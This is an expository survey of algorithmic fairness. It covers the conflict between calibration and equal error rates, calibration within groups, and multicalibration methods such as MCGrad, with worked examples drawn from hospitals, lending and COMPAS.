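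Suppose a hospital accepts diagnoses with confidence 0.9 and sends those with confidence 0.5 to a doctor. Group A has 300 diagnoses at each confidence level, and group B has 100 at 0.9 and 500 at 0.5. If the confidence is calibrated in both groups, accuracy is 70 percent in group A and 57 percent in group B. The hospital accepts 17 percent of the wrong diagnoses in group A but only 4 percent in group B. It sends 36 percent of the right diagnoses in group A to a doctor, and 74 percent in group B. If the accuracies were equal, weak group-wise calibration would not force these rates to differ, even if the base rates of the classes differed between the groups.

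### Keeping calibration and one measure of error

Pleiss and colleagues found that calibration can coexist with only one balance constraint, such as an equal $c_{fp}$, an equal $c_{fn}$ or an equal weighted sum of the two. If the predictions for the group with the higher error cannot improve, those for the other group have to get worse. The best way to worsen them while keeping calibration is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate.

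Even one constraint may be impossible to satisfy. In the two groups of 600, $c_{fp}$ is 0.32 for group A and 0.23 for group B. Replacing every score in group B with the group's base rate would raise its $c_{fp}$ only to 0.30. The two groups cannot have equal $c_{fn}$ either, because it is 0.53 for group B and could rise only to 0.50 for group A. The sum of $c_{fp}$ and $c_{fn}$ can be equal across the groups, but only if about 203 of the 600 people in group A receive a score of 0.5 regardless of what is known about them. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to assigning scores this way in health care or criminal justice, and suggest that it may be better to choose one goal.

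### Small tolerances

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue that the conflict matters less in practice, because few people insist on exactly equal rates. They counted the possible combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV for two groups on a fine grid. They found 3,640 when the rates had to be equal, and 199,314 when the rates could differ by up to 10 percentage points.

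Chouldechova's identity implies that allowing small differences in PPV and FNR between groups can greatly reduce the gap in their false positive rates. With the COMPAS base rates, a PPV of 67.5 percent and an FNR of 40 percent for both races would give false positive rates of 30 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. If the PPV were instead 70 percent for Black defendants and 65 percent for white defendants, and the FNR 42.5 and 37.5 percent respectively, the false positive rates would be 26 and 22 percent. None of these three rates would then differ between the groups by more than five points.

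Bell and colleagues also looked for such combinations in five real datasets. For employment by race, they found suitable selections of any size. They found none for Ukrainian students' German test results, where the base rates were 27 percent in rural areas and 9 percent in urban ones. They also found none for Ukrainian-language results by sex, although the base rates of 11 and 4 percent differ by only about six points. The base rates enter Chouldechova's identity through the ratio $p/(1-p)$, which is 2.7 times as high for boys as for girls.

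Their search used the true outcomes to decide whom to select, so a success shows that a suitable selection exists, but a model would still have to find it from the available data. The results also do not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that the conflict persists when the tolerances are small enough.

In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion than calibration, called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets Spanning, but Spanning is also compatible with equal error rates in non-trivial cases.

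### Calibrated scores, equal errors in decisions

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by requiring that the scores be calibrated and that only the decisions have equal error rates. They prove that applying a given threshold to a calibrated score can produce a set of decisions exactly when, in each group, the share of positive outcomes is at least the threshold among flagged people and below it among the rest.

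We can do this for the two groups of 600 by moving 117 randomly chosen people in group A from the higher score to the lower one, and 39 people in group B the other way. We then set each score to the frequency of positive outcomes among the people who receive it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 183 people at 0.80 | 139 people at 0.63 |
| Below the threshold | 417 people at 0.37 | 461 people at 0.20 |
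| False positive rate | 12% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 51% | 51% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the error rates are equal at the single threshold of 0.5. But the number of wrong decisions rises from 240 to about 334. Among flagged people, 80 percent in group A and 63 percent in group B have a positive outcome. The 39 people in group B now have a score of 0.63 although their risk is 0.2.

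Equalizing error rates can worsen decisions less when the scores are more detailed. Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the difference in COMPAS error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used survey data with more than 1,800 features to simulate a lender. With the most accurate scores, 79.5 percent of creditworthy applicants with higher education received loans, compared with 66.1 percent of those without it. Their method made both figures 72.7 percent and raised the lender's loss only from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving out the sensitive features instead lowered the figures to 60.3 and 51.8 percent and raised the loss to 0.591.

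### A budget for unfairness

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an exact relation between the two kinds of unfairness. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated overall,

$$\delta_C + \delta_B = \text{MSE}\times\bigl[P(A \mid Y=1) - P(A \mid Y=0)\bigr].$$

Here $\delta_C$ is the weighted average difference in outcomes between members of group A and group B with the same score. The imbalance $\delta_B$ is the weighted average difference in scores between members of the two groups with the same outcome. The weights are largest where both groups are well represented. MSE is the mean squared error of the score, and $P(A \mid Y=1)$ is group A's share of the positive outcomes. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

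In the two original groups of 600, group A has 62.5 percent of the positive outcomes and 41.7 percent of the negative ones, a difference of 0.208. The next table compares three ways of scoring the two groups.

| Score | MSE | Budget | Miscalibration $\delta_C$ | Imbalance $\delta_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 |
| The group's base rate, 0.5 or 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
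| 0.4 for everyone | 0.24 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |

Changing a score without changing its accuracy can only shift unfairness from one kind to the other, and making the score less accurate increases the total unfairness. In experiments on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase both the other kind and the total.

The table also explains a seemingly contrary result by Liu and colleagues, who prove that a trained score violates equal error rates more strongly as it approaches the ideal score. Going from 0.4 for everyone to the detailed scores increases the imbalance from 0 to 0.033 because calibration within the groups improves, but the total still falls.

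The budget is an incomplete measure of unfairness because differences of opposite sign cancel, and because the weights are derived mathematically rather than chosen to reflect which errors are worse. With several unordered classes, the identity applies to each class separately.

The paper also shows that the conflict can disappear for numerical outcomes. In its example, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is 0.25 for outcomes in the lower half and 0.75 for those in the upper half, and group membership depends only on the half. The score is then calibrated on average in both groups, and people with the same outcome always receive the same score. The classifier that confuses only precancerous and malignant lesions avoids the conflict in a similar way.

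### Calibrated scores that hurt the qualified

A score can be calibrated within each group and still be seriously unfair. Suppose the two groups of 600 are loan applicants, a positive outcome means repaying the loan, and a bank lends to anyone with a score above 0.5. The bank studies the applicants in group A carefully but gives everyone in group B a score of 0.3, the group's base rate. Its scores are calibrated in both groups, but it now refuses the 100 applicants in group B who have an 80 percent chance of repaying.

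Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that this can happen without any intention to discriminate. An algorithm that maximises the bank's returns may concentrate on the group with more good customers. Requiring strong group-wise calibration would not help, because a classifier that assigns every member of a group that group's base rates also meets this condition.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use redlining, an illegal practice in which banks deny loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, to show that scores calibrated within groups can still be used to discriminate. A bank could estimate risk from the neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can then use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. It does not need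 to know anyone's race to do this, so checking that race is not an input would not reveal the problem.

In the loan example, the mean squared error in group B rises from 0.16 to 0.21 when the bank discards the detailed scores, while the calibration error stays at zero. An auditor could discover this by training a better model on the information that the bank ignored. As a remedy, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which would also require the bank's scores to be calibrated for smaller groups, such as members of group B with steady incomes, for whom a score of 0.3 may be far too low.

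## Methods for calibrating within groups, few or many

Calibrating a classifier within groups is simplest when there are only two groups and the developer knows who belongs to each. Brahmbhatt and colleagues propose two methods for this case, one applied after training and one applied during it.

### A temperature for each group

Ordinary temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number. Brahmbhatt and colleagues instead fit a separate temperature on each group's held-out data, and the classifier scales each new person's logits by the temperature for that person's group. As with a single temperature, accuracy stays the same.

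Fitting a separate temperature for each sex works well if, for example, the network is too confident about every man and not confident enough about every woman. With three or more classes, however, it can make correct probabilities wrong. In an earlier example, a classifier gave everyone probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a benign, precancerous and malignant lesion. Minimising the log loss separately for each sex gives a temperature of about 0.65 for women and 1.6 for men.

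| | Original prediction | After scaling | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.71, 0.24, 0.04) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Men | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.51, 0.33, 0.17) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |

The confidence is now closer to its true value for both sexes. But the probability of malignancy, which was correct for everyone, is now less than half the true value for women and about two thirds too high for men.

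The second method changes the training loss. Brahmbhatt and colleagues compute the loss $L$ separately for the members of each group in a training batch, $B_0$ and $B_1$, and then combine the two:

$$L_g = (1-\rho)\,L(B_0) + \rho\,L(B_1).$$

Setting $\rho$ to the second group's share of the data gives the ordinary loss, while $\rho = 1/2$ gives both groups equal weight, however small one is. They try values between the two. For $L$ they use several existing losses designed to improve calibration, such as the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

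One of these losses, MMCE, compares examples in pairs, much like the kernel calibration error. Its grouped version also includes pairs with one member from each group, so errors in the two groups can cancel. Suppose the confidence is always 0.6, which is 0.1 too high for women and 0.1 too low for men. With $\rho = 1/2$, the pairs within each group together contribute 0.01/4 and the mixed pairs contribute −0.01/2, so the loss is zero. Minimising it therefore does not guarantee calibration in either group.

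### Keeping each group's class proportions

Brahmbhatt and colleagues count a model as fair if it does not amplify differences between groups that already exist in the data. In their example of doctors and nurses, a fair model should label 20 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men as doctors, as in the data. They measure departures from this with a variant of a criterion called proportional equality:

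$$\text{PE} = \max_k \left|\frac{P(Y=k \mid A=1)}{P(Y=k \mid A=0)} - \frac{P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=1)}{P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=0)}\right|,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the label the model assigns and lower values are better. If men are group 1 and the model labels 80 percent of men and 15 percent of women as doctors, the ratio for doctors is 5.33 instead of 3.5, so PE is 1.83. Making women group 1 would give 1.58 for the same model.

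With two classes and different base rates, PE is zero only if the model has the right proportions in both groups. With three classes, it can be zero even when the proportions are wrong. For instance, true proportions of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for women and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for men have the same women-to-men ratio in each class as assigned proportions of (0.25, 0.65, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.65, 0.2).

Strong group-wise calibration guarantees the right proportions if the model draws each label at random from its probability vector. A person with the vector $v$ then receives label $k$ with probability $v_k$, so the share of group $a$ that receives the label is the group's average prediction:

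$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=a) = E\bigl[g_k(X) \mid A=a\bigr] = P(Y=k \mid A=a).$$

The second equality holds because, as shown earlier, calibration within a group makes the average prediction equal the base rate. Class-wise calibration within groups is enough for this argument, but weak calibration is not.

However, most classifiers choose the most likely class instead of drawing labels at random, and the guarantee then fails. Suppose a model knows only a person's sex, is strongly calibrated for both women and men, and reports a 20 percent chance of "doctor" for each woman and 70 percent for each man.

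| How the model assigns labels | Women labelled doctors | Men labelled doctors | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the probabilities | 20% | 70% | 68% | 58% |
| Always the likeliest class | 0% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Choosing the most likely class increases a difference of 50 percentage points to 100. Drawing labels at random preserves the proportions but lowers accuracy by 12 points in each group. Few hospitals or courts would accept random labels, so the result is more useful as a statement about average probabilities than about decisions.

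### Results on seven data sets

Brahmbhatt and colleagues tested their methods with a small neural network on seven data sets of 452 to 5,278 examples, including income, credit and recidivism records. They used an eighth of each data set for testing, so the smallest test set had about 57 examples. Every task had two classes. They treat weak and strong calibration as equivalent for two-class tasks and report only the weak ECE, so their results don't distinguish between the two kinds of calibration.

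Separate temperatures lowered the ECE on all seven data sets, but only by 0.25 to 2.29 percent of its value. The largest reduction would take an ECE of 0.100 to about 0.098. Proportional equality, measured with randomly drawn labels, improved by at most 0.57 percent on four data sets and worsened by up to 4.84 percent on the other three.

The training losses had larger effects, but improving either ECE or proportional equality made the other worse. When Brahmbhatt and colleagues chose the loss and settings with the lowest ECE, the ECE fell by 12 to 26 percent compared with ordinary training, but proportional equality worsened on all seven data sets, by 60 to 7,100 percent. When they chose for proportional equality instead, it improved by 82 to 98 percent, but the ECE rose by 5 to 107 percent and accuracy fell on every data set, by as much as 46 percent.

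This does not contradict the proof, which requires calibration within each group. The ECE in these experiments pools the two groups, so it can fall while the groups' errors grow in opposite directions. The percentages are probably so large because the baseline, the best value that ordinary training reached at any point, is close to zero. Brahmbhatt and colleagues also picked these best values on the test data, which a developer could not do in practice. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well either method calibrates within groups.

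### Groups that overlap

Everyone belongs to many groups at once. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) points out that recalibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. Suppose a hospital gives every patient a risk score of 0.3, and the four groups in the table are equally large.

| | Actual risk | Recalibrated by sex | Recalibrated by age |
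|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Younger women | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Older men | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Younger men | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two recalibrations give different predictions for younger women and older men, and the same wrong prediction for older women. The hospital could recalibrate each of the four combinations of sex and age separately, but 20 yes-or-no attributes would give more than a million combinations, most with too few patients to recalibrate reliably.

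Multicalibration asks for less. The developer specifies a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, which may overlap, and the predictor must be approximately calibrated in each of them:

$$\bigl|P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=v,\ X\in S) - v\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } v.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced the idea for two-class problems, allow exceptions for a fraction $\alpha$ of each group because some scores are too rare to check. A group can be any set of people that a simple program can pick out from their data, such as everyone with a given combination of four attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 77,520 such groups. The groups need not be related to a sensitive attribute.

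### The original algorithm

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts with any predictor, or with a score of 0.5 for everyone, and divides the scores into narrow levels. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find a group and a score level, with enough members between them, where the average score differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance.
2. Add the difference to the score of every person in that group and level, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
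3. Check all groups and levels again, and stop when no large gap remains.

At the hospital, women have an average risk of 0.4, so the algorithm raises their score from 0.3 to 0.4. It then lowers the men's score to 0.2. Next it takes the older people with a score of 0.4, who are all women, and raises their score to 0.5. Three more shifts correct the other combinations. If the collection had contained only women and men, the algorithm would have stopped after two shifts and left the older women's score 0.1 too low.

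The procedure must stop because every shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the true probability for person $i$, $x_i$ the current score and $\delta$ the average of $p_i - x_i$ over the $m$ people whose scores change. The sum of squared distances then falls by

$$\sum_i (p_i - x_i)^2 - \sum_i (p_i - x_i - \delta)^2 = 2\delta\sum_i(p_i - x_i) - m\delta^2 = m\delta^2.$$

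At the hospital, the average squared distance starts at 0.02. The first two shifts each move the predictions for half the patients by 0.1 and lower the average by 0.005. The other four each move the predictions for a quarter of the patients and lower the average by 0.0025, so it reaches zero after six shifts.

In general, the algorithm makes a shift only if both the shift and the group are above a minimum size, so each shift uses up at least a minimum amount of a limited total. If $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population and $\lambda$ is the width of a score level, the number of shifts is at most of order $1/(\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$. If $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are all 0.1, this bound is about 100,000, ignoring constants.

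The same argument shows that multicalibration, unlike equal error rates, need not conflict with accuracy. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the procedure can only lower any proper loss, including squared loss, although it makes the predictor more complex.

With a limited sample, the observed frequencies are only estimates, so the algorithm can correct for chance patterns. This risk is greater because the results of earlier checks determine which people later checks compare. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce the risk by restricting the information the algorithm gets from the data. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a group and level, and receives an estimate of the observed frequency only if the two are far apart.

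### When post-processing helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular data sets, two of text and two of images. Every task had two classes, and for each data set they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors or Black women. They compared ordinary training with the original multicalibration algorithm and a later family of algorithms by the calibration error of the worst group.

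For simple neural networks on tabular data, the multicalibration algorithms did not improve the worst group's error. Models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated within the groups, as one would expect from Liu and colleagues' theorem on ordinary training. The algorithms did help models that were initially poorly calibrated, as well as large image and language models, for which there was more data.

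Platt scaling and isotonic regression, two standard recalibration methods that ignore the groups, sometimes did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Both are much faster and have no settings to tune, whereas the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and overfit easily. These results may understate the benefit of multicalibration, because chance inflates the measured error of small groups and the worst group is often small.

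### MCGrad

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe MCGrad, an algorithm that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. They argue that companies had rarely adopted multicalibration, partly because developers had to define every group with a yes-or-no test, such as "is an adult in the US". With MCGrad, developers only have to list features, such as age and country.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the features together with the model's current score, so a branch can single out, for example, young people in one country with scores above 0.8. The trees' output adjusts the log odds of the score. This changes which people fall in each score range, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new scores until the loss on separate validation data stops falling. If the first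 round doesn't reduce that loss, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

Tax and colleagues corrected a logistic regression on 11 public data sets with 11,000 to 3.2 million examples. Their measure, which resembles that of Guy and colleagues, is based on the group with the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration. They applied it to a short list of named groups and to a large collection of groups generated from combinations of features.

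| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| DFMC, another tree-based method | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

DFMC and the original algorithm work from a list of groups, so the generated collection is a harder test for them. On the named groups, DFMC nearly matched MCGrad. Isotonic regression did poorly here, unlike in some of Hansen and colleagues' results. The starting model is one likely reason. Logistic regression cannot represent many patterns that a neural network learns, and isotonic regression cannot add them because it uses only the model's score.

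MCGrad is also much faster with many groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm.

Tax and colleagues evaluated MCGrad on 147 two-class models in production. On one platform, they compared it with Platt scaling in live experiments on 27 models, and it did significantly better on 24. On another platform with 120 models, it lowered the log loss for 88.7 percent of them and the ECE for 86.0 percent. The median change in ECE was a 54 percent reduction, but in the worst tenth of cases the ECE rose by at least 7.6 percent. Tax and colleagues traced most of a sample of the failures to mistakes in how developers had set up the training and test data.

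These production figures measure overall accuracy and calibration. They show that multicalibration can be fast and commercially useful, but not how much it reduced errors within groups of Meta's users.

### What groups cost in data

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes that multicalibration with two classes requires about $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Calibration without groups requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, this is about a million examples compared with 10,000. The original multicalibration algorithm is guaranteed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with about $1/\varepsilon^7$ examples, when its guarantee is converted to the same error measure.

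Without groups, a predictor can report the overall base rate for everyone, so it only has to estimate one frequency. The proof for groups uses an example with about $1/\varepsilon$ kinds of input whose true probabilities rise step by step. The groups overlap so that a multicalibrated predictor must get nearly all of these probabilities right. Estimating each one to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the total is about $1/\varepsilon^3$.

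The larger sample requirement applies only if the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, although very slow growth is enough. If the number of groups is fixed at $G$, they divide the population into at most $2^G$ combinations of membership. Estimating the base rate in every combination takes about $2^G/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is manageable for women and men but not for 20 overlapping groups.

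The error in these results is the group's ECE multiplied by its share of the population, so bounding it protects small groups poorly. For a group with 1 percent of the population, this error cannot exceed 0.01. To guarantee an ECE of at most 0.1 within that group, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.001, and the general formula would then require a billion examples.

Okoroafor considers collections of groups too large to list, such as all small decision trees over a patient's data. The learner can then only call a search procedure that returns the group that best fits a given pattern of errors. It needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the groups can divide in every possible way. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 100,000 examples, while a learner with enough computing power to go through the groups one by one needs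 about 11,000. Some methods with good guarantees choose scores partly at random, so the same patient could receive different scores on different days. Okoroafor shows how to avoid this under a mild assumption about the inputs.

Checking whether a predictor is multicalibrated can be harder than training one that is. Okoroafor proves that for some collections of groups, learning a multicalibrated predictor is computationally feasible, but even approximating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. This can make it hard for a regulator to audit a large collection of groups, though the regulator can still check a short list of named groups one at a time.

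All these numbers refer to correctly labelled examples. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, Futami and Ishida (2026) show how to estimate and reduce the error in some two-class problems without them. One method needs only some positive examples, some unlabelled ones and the overall share of positives.

### Many classes and many groups

With three or more classes, the strongest requirement is strong calibration in every group of the collection. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) described this as practically infeasible with more than a few classes, because the data required grows exponentially with the number of classes.

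In October 2026, Huang and colleagues worked out the cost for a forecaster that makes one prediction at a time against an adversary. For $T$ forecasts and $K$ classes, the lowest cumulative error that a forecaster can guarantee, ignoring constants and logarithms, is about

$$K^{1/(s+2)}\; T^{(s+1)/(s+2)}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of dimensions in which the true outcome probabilities vary. Because the $K$ probabilities sum to 1, $s$ is at most $K-1$, and in that worst case the error grows as $T^{K/(K+1)}$. Dividing by $T$ gives the average error, which falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $K/\varepsilon^{s+2}$ forecasts. The table gives these counts for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

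| Dimensions in which the probabilities vary | 3 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 (worst case) | 100,000 |
| 9 | – | 10¹² (worst case) |

A large hospital could therefore handle three classes but, in the worst case, not ten. The worst case also requires a suitably chosen collection of overlapping groups. For two separate groups, such as women and men, one could run a forecaster for each, using the faster methods of Peng and of Fishelson and Mohri.

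Real outcome probabilities may vary in far fewer dimensions than the number of classes allows. Suppose each lesion's true probabilities are a mixture of two fixed profiles, such as (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.5, 0.32, 0.18), and only the proportions differ between lesions. All the probability vectors then lie on a straight line, so $s$ is 1. It would also be 1 for two profiles over ten classes.

The forecaster of Huang and colleagues does not require the line or even $s$ as input. It builds a list of possible forecasts from averages of past outcomes within each group, and adds a new average only if nothing similar is on the list. If the probabilities lie on a line, the list stays short, and each forecast on it recurs often enough to check. The guarantee also holds, with some extra error, if the probabilities lie only near the line.

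*Low-Degree Multicalibration* instead weakens the requirement. Its lowest level, called multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group match the group's class frequencies. This extends the condition behind Brahmbhatt and colleagues' proof to many groups. Each higher level also requires the errors in each group to average to zero when weighted by products of the predicted probabilities, with more factors allowed at each level. For a fixed level, the data required grows only polynomially with the number of classes. In two-class problems, the second level already rules out overconfidence within the groups.

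The low levels can still miss serious errors in the whole vector. In an earlier example, each prediction of the six-prediction classifier of Vaicenavicius and colleagues was off by 0.1 for both women and men, in opposite directions. Within each sex, those errors average to zero for every weight with at most two factors, so the classifier passes the first three levels exactly. The fourth level allows three factors, and weighting by the first probability squared times the second gives an average error of 0.0005, which is still within a tolerance of 0.01.

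### Knowing the attribute when the model is used

Most of these methods can be applied to a new person only if that person's group is known. For example, separate temperatures for women and men can't be used if the patient's sex is unknown. The original multicalibration algorithm has the same limitation. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes how to store the algorithm's shifts as a list of rules and apply them in order to each new case. Each rule covers one group and score level, so the user must be able to tell who belongs to the group.

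Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see an advantage in defining groups by characteristics other than the sensitive attribute, because singling people out by that attribute can be illegal. But calibration within groups defined by income or symptoms does not ensure calibration by sex. If the available inputs contain no information about sex and the base rates differ between women and men, no method can achieve strong calibration for both.

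*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) analyses the cases in between. It concerns language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer, and that may favour longer answers or those from their own model family. The correction sees only a numerical summary of the text, which may not reveal whether an answer belongs to such a group. In the simplest case, where the scores are perfectly calibrated given the available information, the gap between score and frequency in a group is at most

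$$\frac{\lambda\,\varphi}{p}.$$

Here $p$ is the group's share of the cases, $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the part of the score's error that the available information cannot explain, and $\varphi$ is the corresponding standard deviation for group membership. The gap is therefore small if the information explains either the errors or group membership well. If the information includes group membership, $\varphi$ is zero.

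In the skin clinic example, the two groups are equal in size and have malignancy rates of 15 and 5 percent. If the inputs carry no information about the group, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and both $\varphi$ and $p$ are 0.5. The bound is then 0.05, which equals the error in each group when everyone gets a score of 0.10.

Now suppose the inputs identify the group correctly for 90 percent of patients. A calibrated model gives a score of 0.14 to patients who appear to belong to the first group and 0.06 to the rest. The average error in the first group falls from 0.05 to 0.018. But the tenth of its members who appear to belong to the other group receive a score of 0.06 when their risk is 0.15. Their error is 0.09, up from 0.05 when the clinic gave everyone the same score.
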